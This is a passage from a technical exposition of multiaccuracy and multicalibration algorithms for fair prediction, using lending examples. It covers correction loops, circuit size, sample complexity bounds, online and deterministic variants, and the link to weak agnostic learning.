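In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the gaps from data. Suppose each estimate is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true gap, and the algorithm corrects a group when the estimate exceeds $3\varepsilon/4$. Each correction then still lowers the distance by at least $3\varepsilon^2\gamma/16$, so the algorithm makes at most $4/(3\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ corrections, and when it stops, no true gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. Because the algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages like these, it is a statistical query algorithm,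 which will matter for the hardness results. The next section covers how many examples the estimates require.

### Where the corrections lead

In the example, the true probability is $0.2$, plus $0.4$ if the person has $A$, plus $0.2$ if the person has $B$. This is a weighted sum of the three tests, and making $\varepsilon$ small enough would bring the predictions as close to it as we like.

When $p^*$ is not such a sum, the corrections converge to a different function. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) studies a general form of the loop that covers other loss functions too. For squared error, its result implies that the limit is the closest point to $p^*$ among all functions that differ from the starting predictor by a weighted sum of tests, or by a limit of such sums. The 400 borrowers in the section on multiaccuracy had repayment rates of 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, and the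 tests could not isolate the young renters. Starting from 1/2, the loop would approach predictions of 0.55, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75 for these borrowers, the same as least-squares regression.

The choice of starting predictor matters because the loop corrects only errors that the tests detect. If we start from someone else's predictor, the loop keeps the part of its predictions that is orthogonal to the tests, whether that part is right or wrong.

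Ye and Li also show that after $B$ corrections, the remaining excess error is at most a constant divided by $B$, provided that the error each correction targets is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one available. They warn that although clipping always reduces squared error or leaves it unchanged, it can increase other convex losses.

### Correcting one predicted value at a time

For multicalibration, the algorithm corrects slices of groups, where a slice is the members of a group whose predictions fall in the same interval of width $\lambda$. It again starts with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone. It then checks every slice that holds at least a share $\varepsilon\lambda$ of its group, comparing the average prediction with the share of members who have the outcome. If the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$, it shifts the slice's predictions by the difference and clips them to $[0,1]$.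 When no slice needs correcting, it gives everyone in an interval the average prediction of that interval, which brings the permitted error to $\varepsilon + \lambda$.

Here is a run on the same population with the same three groups:

| Slice corrected | Shift | A0B0 | A0B1 | A1B0 | A1B1 | Mean squared distance to $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| People with $A$, at 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
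| Everyone, at 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| People with $B$, at 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0075 |
| People with $B$, at 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Everyone, at 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone, at 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second correction applies to everyone at 0.5, but the people with $A$ have already moved to 0.7, so it reaches only the people without $A$. No group in $C$ consists of those people, but the predictor's values separate them from the rest, so the algorithm can make finer corrections than the groups alone would allow. Six corrections recover the true probabilities exactly, whereas the six corrections of whole groups left a distance of 0.0053.

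The level sets also change as the algorithm runs, so one correction can create another error to fix. After the second correction, the people at 0.3 are calibrated as a whole, since half of them have a true probability of 0.2 and half 0.4. Moving the people with $B$ up to 0.4 leaves only the others at 0.3, where the prediction is now too high. Because the slices depend on earlier corrections, we don't know in advance which averages we may have to estimate, as we do with whole groups. This makes it harder to reuse the same examples.

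The progress argument carries over without change. A slice that the algorithm corrects has a gap above $\varepsilon$ and holds at least a share $\varepsilon\lambda\gamma$ of the population, so each correction lowers the distance by more than $\varepsilon^2 \cdot \varepsilon\lambda\gamma$. The number of corrections is less than

$$\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^3\lambda\gamma}.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues get the same bound, up to a constant factor, with estimated averages. For $\varepsilon = \lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, multicalibration with exact averages takes at most 50,000 corrections, compared with 500 for multiaccuracy. The limit is 100 times higher because a slice may contain only 1 percent of its group.

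The algorithm can work without a minimum slice size. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), it corrects the slice with the largest product of squared gap and share of the population, since that correction should reduce squared error the most, and rounds the new value to a grid of width $\alpha$. It stops once the sum of these products over all predicted values is below $\alpha$ for every test. Until then, for some test, at least one of the roughly $1/\alpha$ predicted values must contribute about $\alpha^2$ or more, so the algorithm halts within $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. Tiny slices need no special treatment because they contribute little to the sum.

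### The size of the finished predictor

The algorithm only needs to store each correction as a rule, such as "if the applicant is under 30 and rents, and the current prediction is between 0.4 and 0.5, add 0.06." It doesn't have to change each individual's prediction separately, which would be impractical for a large population. To predict for new applicants, including those who were not in the training data, we start at 1/2 and apply the rules in order.

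This gives a bound on the size of the predictor as a circuit. Suppose that a circuit of size $s$ can decide membership in each group. For every correction, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues append a copy of that membership circuit, a comparison that checks whether the current prediction lies in the right interval, and an adder with the shift built in. With $\lambda$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ there are $O(1/(\varepsilon^4\gamma))$ corrections, so some multicalibrated predictor has size

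$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon^4\gamma}\right),$$

if we ignore the cost of arithmetic on the predictions, which adds the number of bits of precision to $s$.

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $s$ in the bound is 200,000 before constants, and halving $\varepsilon$ makes it 16 times larger. Multiaccuracy has a smaller bound, because the same construction with whole groups gives $O(s/(\varepsilon^2\gamma))$.

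Later results on the exponent of $\varepsilon$ use the form of multiaccuracy that weights errors by group size, so $\gamma$ plays no part. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) cites a lower bound that matches the regularity lemma. Any construction that treats the tests as black boxes must, in the worst case, call them on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Also calibrating the predictor on the whole population doesn't change this order. It only adds circuitry of size roughly $1/\beta^3$ for a calibration error of $\beta$, which operates on the tests' outputs without calling them again.

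The exponent is higher for multicalibration. Dwork and Tankala observed in *Supersimulators* (September 2025) that every known construction had an exponent above 2. They gave 4 as the exponent for a version in which, for most predicted values, all groups meet the standard at once. The higher exponent is one reason several recent papers replace multicalibration with calibrated multiaccuracy where the weaker guarantee is enough.

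### The effect on accuracy

Many fairness requirements make a predictor less accurate. Correcting for multicalibration mostly does the opposite, because each correction brings the predictions closer to $p^*$.

Suppose a lender already has a predictor $h$, perhaps a neural network, that is accurate overall but badly calibrated on some groups. The lender can start the loop from $h$ instead of 1/2. Every correction lowers the mean squared distance to $p^*$, so before the final step the predictor is at least as accurate as $h$. The final step replaces the predictions in each interval with their average, which can add at most $\lambda/2$ to the distance.

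A good starting point also saves time, because the number of corrections is at most the initial distance divided by the minimum drop. If $h$ has a mean squared distance of 0.01 to $p^*$, the bound is 25 times smaller than for a start at a distance of 1/4. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) proves a similar bound for predictors of properties of an outcome other than its mean, where the number of updates is at most proportional to the difference in score between the starting predictor and the true one.

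Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more general result about a whole set $H$ of candidate predictors. They add the level sets of every $h$ in $H$ to the class of groups and run the algorithm on this larger class. To see why that helps, take the people to whom $h$ gives the value $v$, and among them those to whom the new predictor gives $u$. If the new predictor is perfectly calibrated on the level sets of $h$, then $p^*$ averages to $u$ among these people, and

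$$\mathbb{E}[(v - p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(u - p^*)^2] = v^2 - 2vu - u^2 + 2u^2 = (v - u)^2.$$

So wherever the new predictor differs from $h$, its squared error is lower by exactly the square of the difference. In the district where everyone received 0.6, changing the residents' predictions to their true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the squared error by $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

When calibration is only approximate, the gain may fall short of this by up to $4\varepsilon + \lambda$. Leaving out level sets that are too small to check adds another $\varepsilon$ to this possible shortfall. With $\lambda = \varepsilon$, the result is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared distance to $p^*$ is less than $6\varepsilon$ above that of the best predictor in $H$. Its circuit size is still $O(s/(\varepsilon^4\gamma))$ if circuits of size $s$ can compute the candidates as well as the groups. A similar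 comparison holds within every sufficiently large level set of a candidate, so good predictions in one part of the population can't offset poor ones elsewhere.

The $6\varepsilon$ bound is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is very small. Predicting 1/2 for everyone already guarantees a distance of at most 0.25, so for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, where the permitted loss is 0.3, the theorem guarantees nothing. The equation behind it is more informative because it shows that large changes to $h$ must improve it.

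All of this assumes that the averages are accurate. When the algorithm estimates them from limited data, some corrections fit chance variation in the sample, and these can move the predictions away from $p^*$. Ye and Li describe a trade-off between calibration and overall error when the loop runs for too long, and recommend stopping early, using separate data to decide when. They also find that even accurate predictors can need correction. In simulations averaged over 50 repetitions, random forests often had a lower squared error than linear regression but could be further off on average within groups defined by sex and ethnicity.

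Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They see the conflict as one between fairness and information, because the ideal would be to predict $p^*$ itself and there isn't enough data to do that. Their conclusion is right if accuracy means squared error and fairness means the kind that multicalibration expresses. A lender who wants equal error rates across groups would still have to give up some accuracy.

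### The scan over all groups

The algorithm's running time depends on the work of finding corrections as well as on their number. Before each correction, the algorithm has to search $C$ for a violated group, and before it can stop, it has to confirm that there is none. Without further knowledge of $C$, it can only check the groups one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore bound the running time by the product of the number of groups, the time needed to test membership in one of them, and a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\lambda$ and $1/\gamma$.

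For conjunctions of four conditions on 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are $\binom{100}{4} = 3{,}921{,}225$ ways to choose the attributes and $2^4 = 16$ ways to set them to yes or no, which makes

$$3{,}921{,}225 \cdot 16 = 62{,}739{,}600$$

groups. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each group holds 1/16 of the population, or 6.25 percent. A threshold of $\gamma = 0.05$ then excludes none of them.

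With ten intervals of predicted values, one pass over the class involves about 627 million comparisons. If the lender has records of 100,000 borrowers, checking whether each borrower belongs to each group takes about $6.3 \cdot 10^{12}$ tests, or an hour and three quarters at a billion tests per second. The algorithm can make many corrections in a single pass, but in the worst case it makes only one, and the maximum of 50,000 corrections would then take almost ten years.

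For any choice of four attributes, each borrower belongs to exactly one of the 16 groups. Going through the data borrower by borrower, and adding each one to the totals for the right group, therefore cuts the work by a factor of 16. Several machines can also split the groups between them. The scan still takes a lot of computation for this class, but it is feasible.

Such savings don't go far, because the number of groups grows so quickly:

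| Conditions in the conjunction | Number of groups | One pass at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,800 | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 63 million | 1.7 hours |
| 8 | 48 trillion | 150 years |
| Any number | $5 \cdot 10^{47}$ | |

The last row counts $3^{100}$ groups because a conjunction may require, forbid or ignore each attribute. Yet 159 bits are enough to name any one of these groups, and testing whether a borrower belongs to it takes at most 100 simple checks. For a given $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, the bound on the number of corrections is the same in every row, but the search for a violated group becomes impossible.

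The lender doesn't need to search if $p^*$ is simple enough to learn directly, because a sufficiently close approximation is multicalibrated on every large group at once. But multicalibration is meant to give a guarantee when $p^*$ is too complicated to learn this way.

A weak agnostic learner could replace the scan and search $C$ without listing it. The progress argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm finds its corrections, so it still holds even if the learner returns something other than a group in $C$.

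## How many labelled examples are needed

A large $C$ makes the search for a violated group slow but has little effect on how many labelled examples the lender needs, because the bounds on that number grow with the logarithm of the number of groups. The natural logarithm is 18 for the 63 million conjunctions of four conditions, and only 110 for all $3^{100}$ conjunctions. A lender could therefore have enough data to check every large conjunction and still lack the computing time. Labelled examples are harder to get than records without outcomes, because the outcome of a mortgage takes years to arrive.

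### Groups fixed in advance

The only outcome information the algorithm needs to correct whole groups is the share of members in each group $S$ who repaid. Corrections change the predictions but not this share, and the lender can compute the average prediction from unlabelled records. So we know before seeing any outcomes which $|C|$ averages to estimate.

Suppose the sample contains $m$ members of $S$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of them who repaid differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for at least one group is at most the sum over all groups, $2|C|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. To keep the total below $\xi$, we need $m \ge \ln(2|C|/\xi)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. A group with a share $\gamma$ of the population supplies about $\gamma n$ of $n$ examples, so it is enough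 to have about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2|C|/\xi)}{2\varepsilon^2\gamma}.$$

This is the order $\log|C|/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$ that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give for multiaccuracy. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\xi = 0.01$, estimating every average to within 0.02 takes about 580,000 examples for the 63 million conjunctions. Using all $3^{100}$ conjunctions multiplies the number of groups by nearly $10^{40}$, but the number of examples given by the formula rises only fivefold, to 2.9 million. Since the algorithm needs estimates within a quarter of the permitted error, these figures correspond to a permitted error of 0.08.

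No method can do much better in the worst case. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that size-weighted multiaccuracy with error $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$, the largest number of individuals that the tests can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. This dimension is at most $\log_2|C|$.

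### Level sets that depend on the sample

Multicalibration needs averages over slices, whose members depend on earlier corrections that the algorithm based on the same sample.

Suppose 10,000 borrowers each have an even chance of repaying, and their records contain 100 yes-or-no attributes unrelated to repayment. For each attribute, people with one answer will by chance have repaid slightly more often in the sample, typically by 0.8 percentage points. Among people with more than 50 of these lucky answers, about 53 percent repaid. For a group of this size fixed in advance, that would be more than four standard deviations above 50 percent, yet new borrowers of the same kind repay at a rate of 50 percent. The correction algorithm can build such groups by itself, by raising predictions for people with lucky answers and then examining everyone whose prediction is high. The union bound doesn't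 cover these groups because they weren't on the list of groups fixed beforehand.

Drawing a fresh sample for every correction solves the problem, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues estimate that doing this naively takes $\log|C|/(\varepsilon^6\gamma^6)$ examples. Their remedy in 2018 was differential privacy. A randomized algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. If the answers hardly depend on any single record, the slices that the algorithm derives from them can't closely fit the random quirks of the sample, so averages over those slices remain reliable.

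They keep the noise small with a "guess-and-check" procedure. For each slice, the algorithm submits its current average prediction as a guess. If the guess is close to the sample average, the reply is only that it is close enough. Otherwise the reply is a noisy estimate of the correct value. Most slices pass, and those replies reveal very little. The amount of data therefore grows with the square root of the number of corrections, but only logarithmically with the number of slices checked. The resulting bound is

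$$O\!\left(\frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2}}\right).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $\log|C|$ is 28 million, compared with 64 trillion for naive resampling. If we knew all the slices in advance, the smaller of these bounds would shrink by a further factor of about 140.

### The rate for multicalibration

Later algorithms avoid the problem by processing the examples in sequence. For each borrower, the algorithm makes a prediction with a rule built only from earlier borrowers, then uses the outcome to update the rule. Each rule is therefore tested on an example that wasn't used to build it. After $T$ examples there are $T$ rules, and the final predictor picks one at random for each prediction.

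*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses this approach to show that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples are enough, and proves that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, since the lender can estimate the overall repayment rate and predict it for everyone. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs a million examples and ordinary calibration needs ten thousand. These rates are for the sum form of the definition, which already weights errors by group size, so they don't depend on $\gamma$. Measured the same way, the 2018 algorithm needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples.

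Counting tests shows where the third power comes from. Each test pairs a group with a pattern of signs over the predicted values, and a grid of $1/\varepsilon$ values allows $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ patterns, so there are $|C| \cdot 2^{1/\varepsilon}$ tests in all. The logarithm of this number, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, is on the order of

$$\frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|C|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 grid values, the sign patterns contribute 69 to the logarithm, while the 63 million groups contribute 18.

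The lower bound holds even when the number of groups grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the matching upper bound allows it to grow as any fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. If the number of groups stays fixed, the rate returns to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because the groups divide the population into at most $2^{|C|}$ cells and the lender can predict the average of each cell using about $2^{|C|}/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Ignoring constants again, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this method needs about 640,000 examples for six groups, which give at most 64 cells, and about 1.28 million for seven.

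To prove the lower bound, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population in which a multicalibrated predictor cannot be much coarser than $p^*$. There are about $m = 1/\varepsilon$ types of people in a fixed order, and $p^*$ rises in steps along that order. Each type's probability also includes a shift of order $1/m$ that depends on a hidden bit. Because $p^*$ is increasing, any predicted value $v$ is too high for everyone before some point in the order and too low for everyone after it. A small collection of groups can approximate all such dividing points, which prevents overestimates and underestimates from cancelling in the multicalibration error. A small error therefore forces the predictions to be close to $p^*$, up to a logarithmic factor.

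Such a predictor reveals the hidden bits. We need about $m^2$ outcomes to tell apart two probabilities that differ by $1/m$, so we need about $m^3$ outcomes for all $m$ types. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 100 types with about 10,000 outcomes each.

Predicting more than a probability takes more examples. A hospital might want to predict the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that $k$ linked quantities like these require about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ examples, or $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for these three. Predicting the variance alone would not work, because the same prediction can be right for each patient and wrong for the patients together. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, each has variance zero, but the two together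 have variance 1/4. Predicting the mean as well distinguishes the two patients.

### Forecasting one case at a time

In the online version of the problem, a forecaster sees one record per round, announces a probability and then learns the outcome. The records are not a random sample, and an adversary may have chosen the outcomes. The error is usually summed over $T$ rounds rather than averaged. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the best possible multicalibration error is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which earlier algorithms had already achieved.

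Suppose a forecaster knows every true probability and rounds it to one of $m$ values. Over $T$ rounds, the rounding adds a total error of up to about $T/m$. Each value comes up about $T/m$ times, so chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{T/m}$ per value, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in total. The two totals are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$. With a million rounds and 100 values, each total is about 10,000.

If only ordinary calibration is required, a forecaster can do slightly better by departing from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. The best exponent for ordinary calibration is unknown, but it lies between 0.543 and a number slightly below 2/3. Online multicalibration is therefore strictly harder, though perhaps only slightly.

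Three groups are enough to penalise such departures if group membership may depend on the prediction as well as the record. Suppose the record reveals the true probability. The first group contains the rounds with predictions well above that probability, the second those with predictions well below it, and the third those with predictions close to it. Frequent departures produce a large error in one of the first two groups, while predictions close to the true probability leave the error due to chance in the third. If membership depends on the record alone, no fixed number of groups can separate the two problems, because a separate forecaster can handle each combination of group memberships, but about $\log^3 T$ groups can separate them.

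Dividing $T^{2/3}$ by $T$ gives an average error of $T^{-1/3}$, so reaching $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds. This is the same rate as with a random sample, so an adversary doesn't change the exponent for multicalibration, as it does for ordinary calibration, where $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds are not enough against an adversary.

### Predictors that give the same answer every time

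A randomized predictor can give two identical applicants different scores, which is a problem if it is meant to guard against unfair treatment. Making the random choices once, during training, and keeping the results can break calibration, as Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Suppose there are two equally common records, A and B. People with record A never repay, and people with record B always do. The predictor gives A a repayment probability of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For B, the probabilities are reversed. One third of the people who receive 1/3 have record B and therefore repay, and two thirds of those who receive 2/3 do, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if we fix one of these two values for each record, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

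Fixing the coins works when every record is rare, because the errors average out. When a record is very common, the lender can estimate its repayment rate directly. But with about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples, records with a share between roughly $\varepsilon^3$ and $\varepsilon$ are too common for the first method and too rare for the second. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that range runs from one person in a million to one in a hundred.

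Noarov and Roth close the gap with confidence intervals. They compute an interval for the repayment rate of each record that appears repeatedly in the sample, and the randomized predictor may only use values near that interval. The interval narrows as the record becomes more common, so the coin toss has less room to change its prediction. Fixing the tosses then gives a deterministic predictor from about $(1/\varepsilon + \log|C|)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is the optimal rate. The best earlier deterministic method needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ examples.

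### Weaker guarantees, fewer examples

For calibrated multiaccuracy, randomization does save data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, determine both rates:

$$\frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/2}} \quad \text{(randomized)}, \qquad \frac{\log|C|}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{(\log|C|)^{1/3}}{\varepsilon^{8/3}} \quad \text{(deterministic)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and for the deterministic rate when $\log|C|$ is at least about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The advantage comes from rounding at random. On a grid of tenths, a score of 0.53 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. Its average stays 0.53, so multiaccuracy is unaffected. With a suitable grid of $m$ values, the calibration errors at neighbouring values also nearly cancel, leaving a rounding error of about $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$. The sampling error is about $\sqrt{m/n}$.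 Balancing it against $1/m$ gives an error of $n^{-1/3}$, the multicalibration rate, while balancing it against $1/m^2$ gives $n^{-2/5}$.

Omniprediction needs still less data. Gibbs and Tibshirani construct a deterministic omnipredictor from about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is now the VC dimension of the competing rules. It covers all bounded proper losses, meaning bounded losses for which reporting the true probability is optimal. They also prove that a deterministic predictor needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ examples to achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, even with a single test, when calibration is measured by the expected calibration error. Multicalibration needs at least as many, so an algorithm that reaches omniprediction through either guarantee uses more data than necessary.

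| Guarantee | Examples, up to logarithms | At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction, proper losses, fixed $d$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 |

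The difference again comes from the number of tests. Decisions made with a cutoff require accuracy only on each side of it, and there are about $1/\varepsilon$ cutoffs, compared with $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ sign patterns. With 100 values, the natural logarithm of the number of tests falls from 69 to less than 5. Noarov and Roth use such cutoff tests to build deterministic omnipredictors at the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate for much broader families of losses.

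Gibbs and Tibshirani also used Walmart sales data to compare methods of combining 43 forecasters' estimates of the chance that a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. An algorithm that aimed for calibrated multiaccuracy did worse than the best single forecaster, while two direct methods for omniprediction did better than that forecaster. The comparison tested only one calibrated multiaccuracy algorithm, on small samples, but the result agrees with the theory.

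### When the learner cannot list the class

The algorithms that reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ go through $C$ test by test, which is impossible for the largest classes. Okoroafor (October 2026) assumes an oracle for empirical risk minimization (ERM), which takes a list of individuals with positive or negative weights and returns the test in $C$ with the largest weighted sum. With this oracle, about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples and $d/\varepsilon^6$ calls are enough, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$. Earlier oracle-based algorithms needed at least about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples. The output can be deterministic if a computer can put the records in a fixed order.

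A learner that can list the class, or a finite approximation to it, needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3} + d\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples. Okoroafor proves that the difference is unavoidable for learners that make polynomially many oracle calls, when $d$ lies between about $1/\varepsilon$ and some fixed power of it. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the rates are $10^{10}$ examples with the oracle and $10^8$ with the list. Here, limiting computation does increase the number of examples needed. The proof uses classes with hidden parameters that the learner can explore only through the oracle, so it doesn't show that any explicitly described class is this hard.

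Swap multicalibration requires about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, even with unlimited computing time, and Okoroafor's oracle-based algorithm uses $d/\varepsilon^4$. Ordinary multicalibration error can be intractable to measure even when ERM is fast, so for some classes learning a multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring how far a given predictor is from multicalibrated.

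## Why finding a violated group is the same problem as weak agnostic learning

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's predictor is too optimistic about self-employed borrowers whose chance of repaying it puts at 0.6. To check, the regulator needs the outcomes of about 1,060 such borrowers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of them who repaid is within 0.05 of the true rate with 99 percent probability, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.1.

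If the regulator doesn't suspect a particular group, it has to consider all of them, but the data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* gives the example of Facebook's hate-speech policy, which protected every group definable by a combination of protected attributes such as race and gender. With 100 attributes there are about $10^{30}$ such groups, yet 40,000 examples, ignoring constants, are enough to estimate an average for each of them to within 0.05. The difficulty is finding a violated group among them. Once someone names one, anyone can confirm the violation on fresh data, but there is no such simple way to confirm that no group is violated, because that claim concerns all $10^{30}$ groups at once.

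Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a weak agnostic learner can find a violated group, and that any multicalibration algorithm can be used as a weak agnostic learner.

### Turning the search into a learning problem

Of 1,000 borrowers, let 200 receive the prediction 0.6:

| Borrowers predicted at 0.6 | Number | Repaid | Share repaid | Sum of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 80 | 36 | 0.45 | +6 |
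| Others | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | −6 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |

The reduction passes the labels in the last column to the learner. Everyone in the level set gets the label $(p(x) - y)/2$, and everyone else gets 0. Here a borrower who repaid gets $-0.2$ and one who defaulted gets $+0.3$. A rule correlates with these labels if it tends to be positive where the predictions are too high and negative where they are too low.

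Let $c$ be the membership rule for the self-employed, with value 1 for members and $-1$ for everyone else. Its correlation with the labels is $(6 + 6)/1000 = 0.012$. In general, write $\ell$ for the label and $S_v$ for the members of a group $S$ who receive the value $v$. If the predictions in the level set are right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,\ell] = \Pr[x \in S_v] \cdot \mathbb{E}[p(x) - y \mid x \in S_v].$$

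In the example this is $0.08 \cdot 0.15 = 0.012$. So whenever a group is violated, some rule in $C$ correlates with the labels, and a weak agnostic learner must then return a rule that also correlates with them. To find groups whose predictions are too low, we reverse the signs of the labels. With ten intervals of predicted values and two signs for each, a complete search takes 20 calls to the learner. If no call returns a rule that correlates with its labels on fresh data, no large group in $C$ has a violation of the size the learner can detect.

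The algorithm first shifts the prediction for the whole level set to its average outcome. Otherwise, errors on members and non-members can cancel, because $c$ is $-1$ on non-members. Suppose the 200 borrowers consisted of 100 self-employed people and 100 others, and half of each group repaid. The prediction of 0.6 would be too high by 0.1 for both groups, but $c$ would have zero correlation with the labels. Shifting the prediction to 0.5 is an ordinary correction and brings the predictions closer to $p^*$.

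### Correcting with a rule that is not a group

The learner doesn't have to return the self-employed, or any other group in $C$. Suppose it returns a rule $h$ that equals 1 for 100 of the 200 borrowers in the table, including 60 of the 80 self-employed, and $-1$ for the other 100. This rule identifies the self-employed only roughly. If the shares in the table are the true probabilities, its expected correlation with the labels is 0.005.

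We now lower the predictions where $h = 1$ and raise them where $h = -1$, in both cases by 0.05:

| Borrowers | Number | True probability | New prediction | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, $h = 1$ | 60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Others, $h = 1$ | 40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Self-employed, $h = -1$ | 20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
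| Others, $h = -1$ | 80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All | 200 | | | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Sixty borrowers now have worse predictions, but the total squared distance to $p^*$ still falls by 0.5. Lowering the predictions of all 80 self-employed borrowers by 0.15 would have reduced it by 1.8, so the less precise rule only slows progress.

The same thing happens whenever $h$ has correlation of at least $\tau$ with the labels. Let $q$ be the level set's share of the population, and replace $p(x)$ with $p(x) - \eta h(x)$ inside the level set. Because of the factor 1/2 in the labels, the average of $h(x)(p(x) - p^*(x))$ over the level set, weighted by its share $q$, is at least $2\tau$. Since $h(x)^2 \le 1$, the mean squared distance falls by at least

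$$2\eta \cdot 2\tau - \eta^2 q = \frac{4\tau^2}{q} \quad \text{for } \eta = \frac{2\tau}{q}.$$

In the example, $\tau = 0.005$ and $q = 0.2$ give a step of 0.05 and a drop of 0.0005, or a total of 0.5 over 1,000 people. The distance starts at no more than 1/4 and each drop is at least $4\tau^2$, so there can be at most $1/(16\tau^2)$ corrections. As with the scan over all groups, this bound doesn't depend on the size of $C$. But the finished predictor consists of the learner's rules instead of membership tests, so it is only as simple as those rules.

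Multiaccuracy doesn't require level sets, so Kanade labels the whole population at once. The labels for each individual $x$ average $p^*(x) - p(x)$, and each correction lowers the distance by at least $\tau^2$.

### Why everyone stays in the sample

Giving the learner only the 200 borrowers at 0.6 would raise the correlation from 0.012 to 0.06, but the learner would then have to work on the distribution of people in that level set. That distribution changes with every correction and depends on the rules the learner returned earlier.

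That would be a serious restriction, because many learners work only for particular distributions. As Kanade notes, researchers first designed weak agnostic learners only for Gaussian data or for uniformly distributed yes-or-no attributes. Even if the whole population has such a distribution, there is no reason to expect it among the people whose current prediction is 0.6.

Using labels of 0 lets each call to the learner use a sample from the same population. If the learner requires labels of $\pm 1$, we can draw each one at random so that its average equals the original label. For example, $+0.3$ becomes $+1$ with probability 0.65 and $-1$ otherwise. A label of 0 becomes $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so all rules do equally well on it on average. The learner therefore needs a guarantee for only one distribution, as in agnostic boosting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take this version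 of the definition from *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*.

### How faint the signal can be

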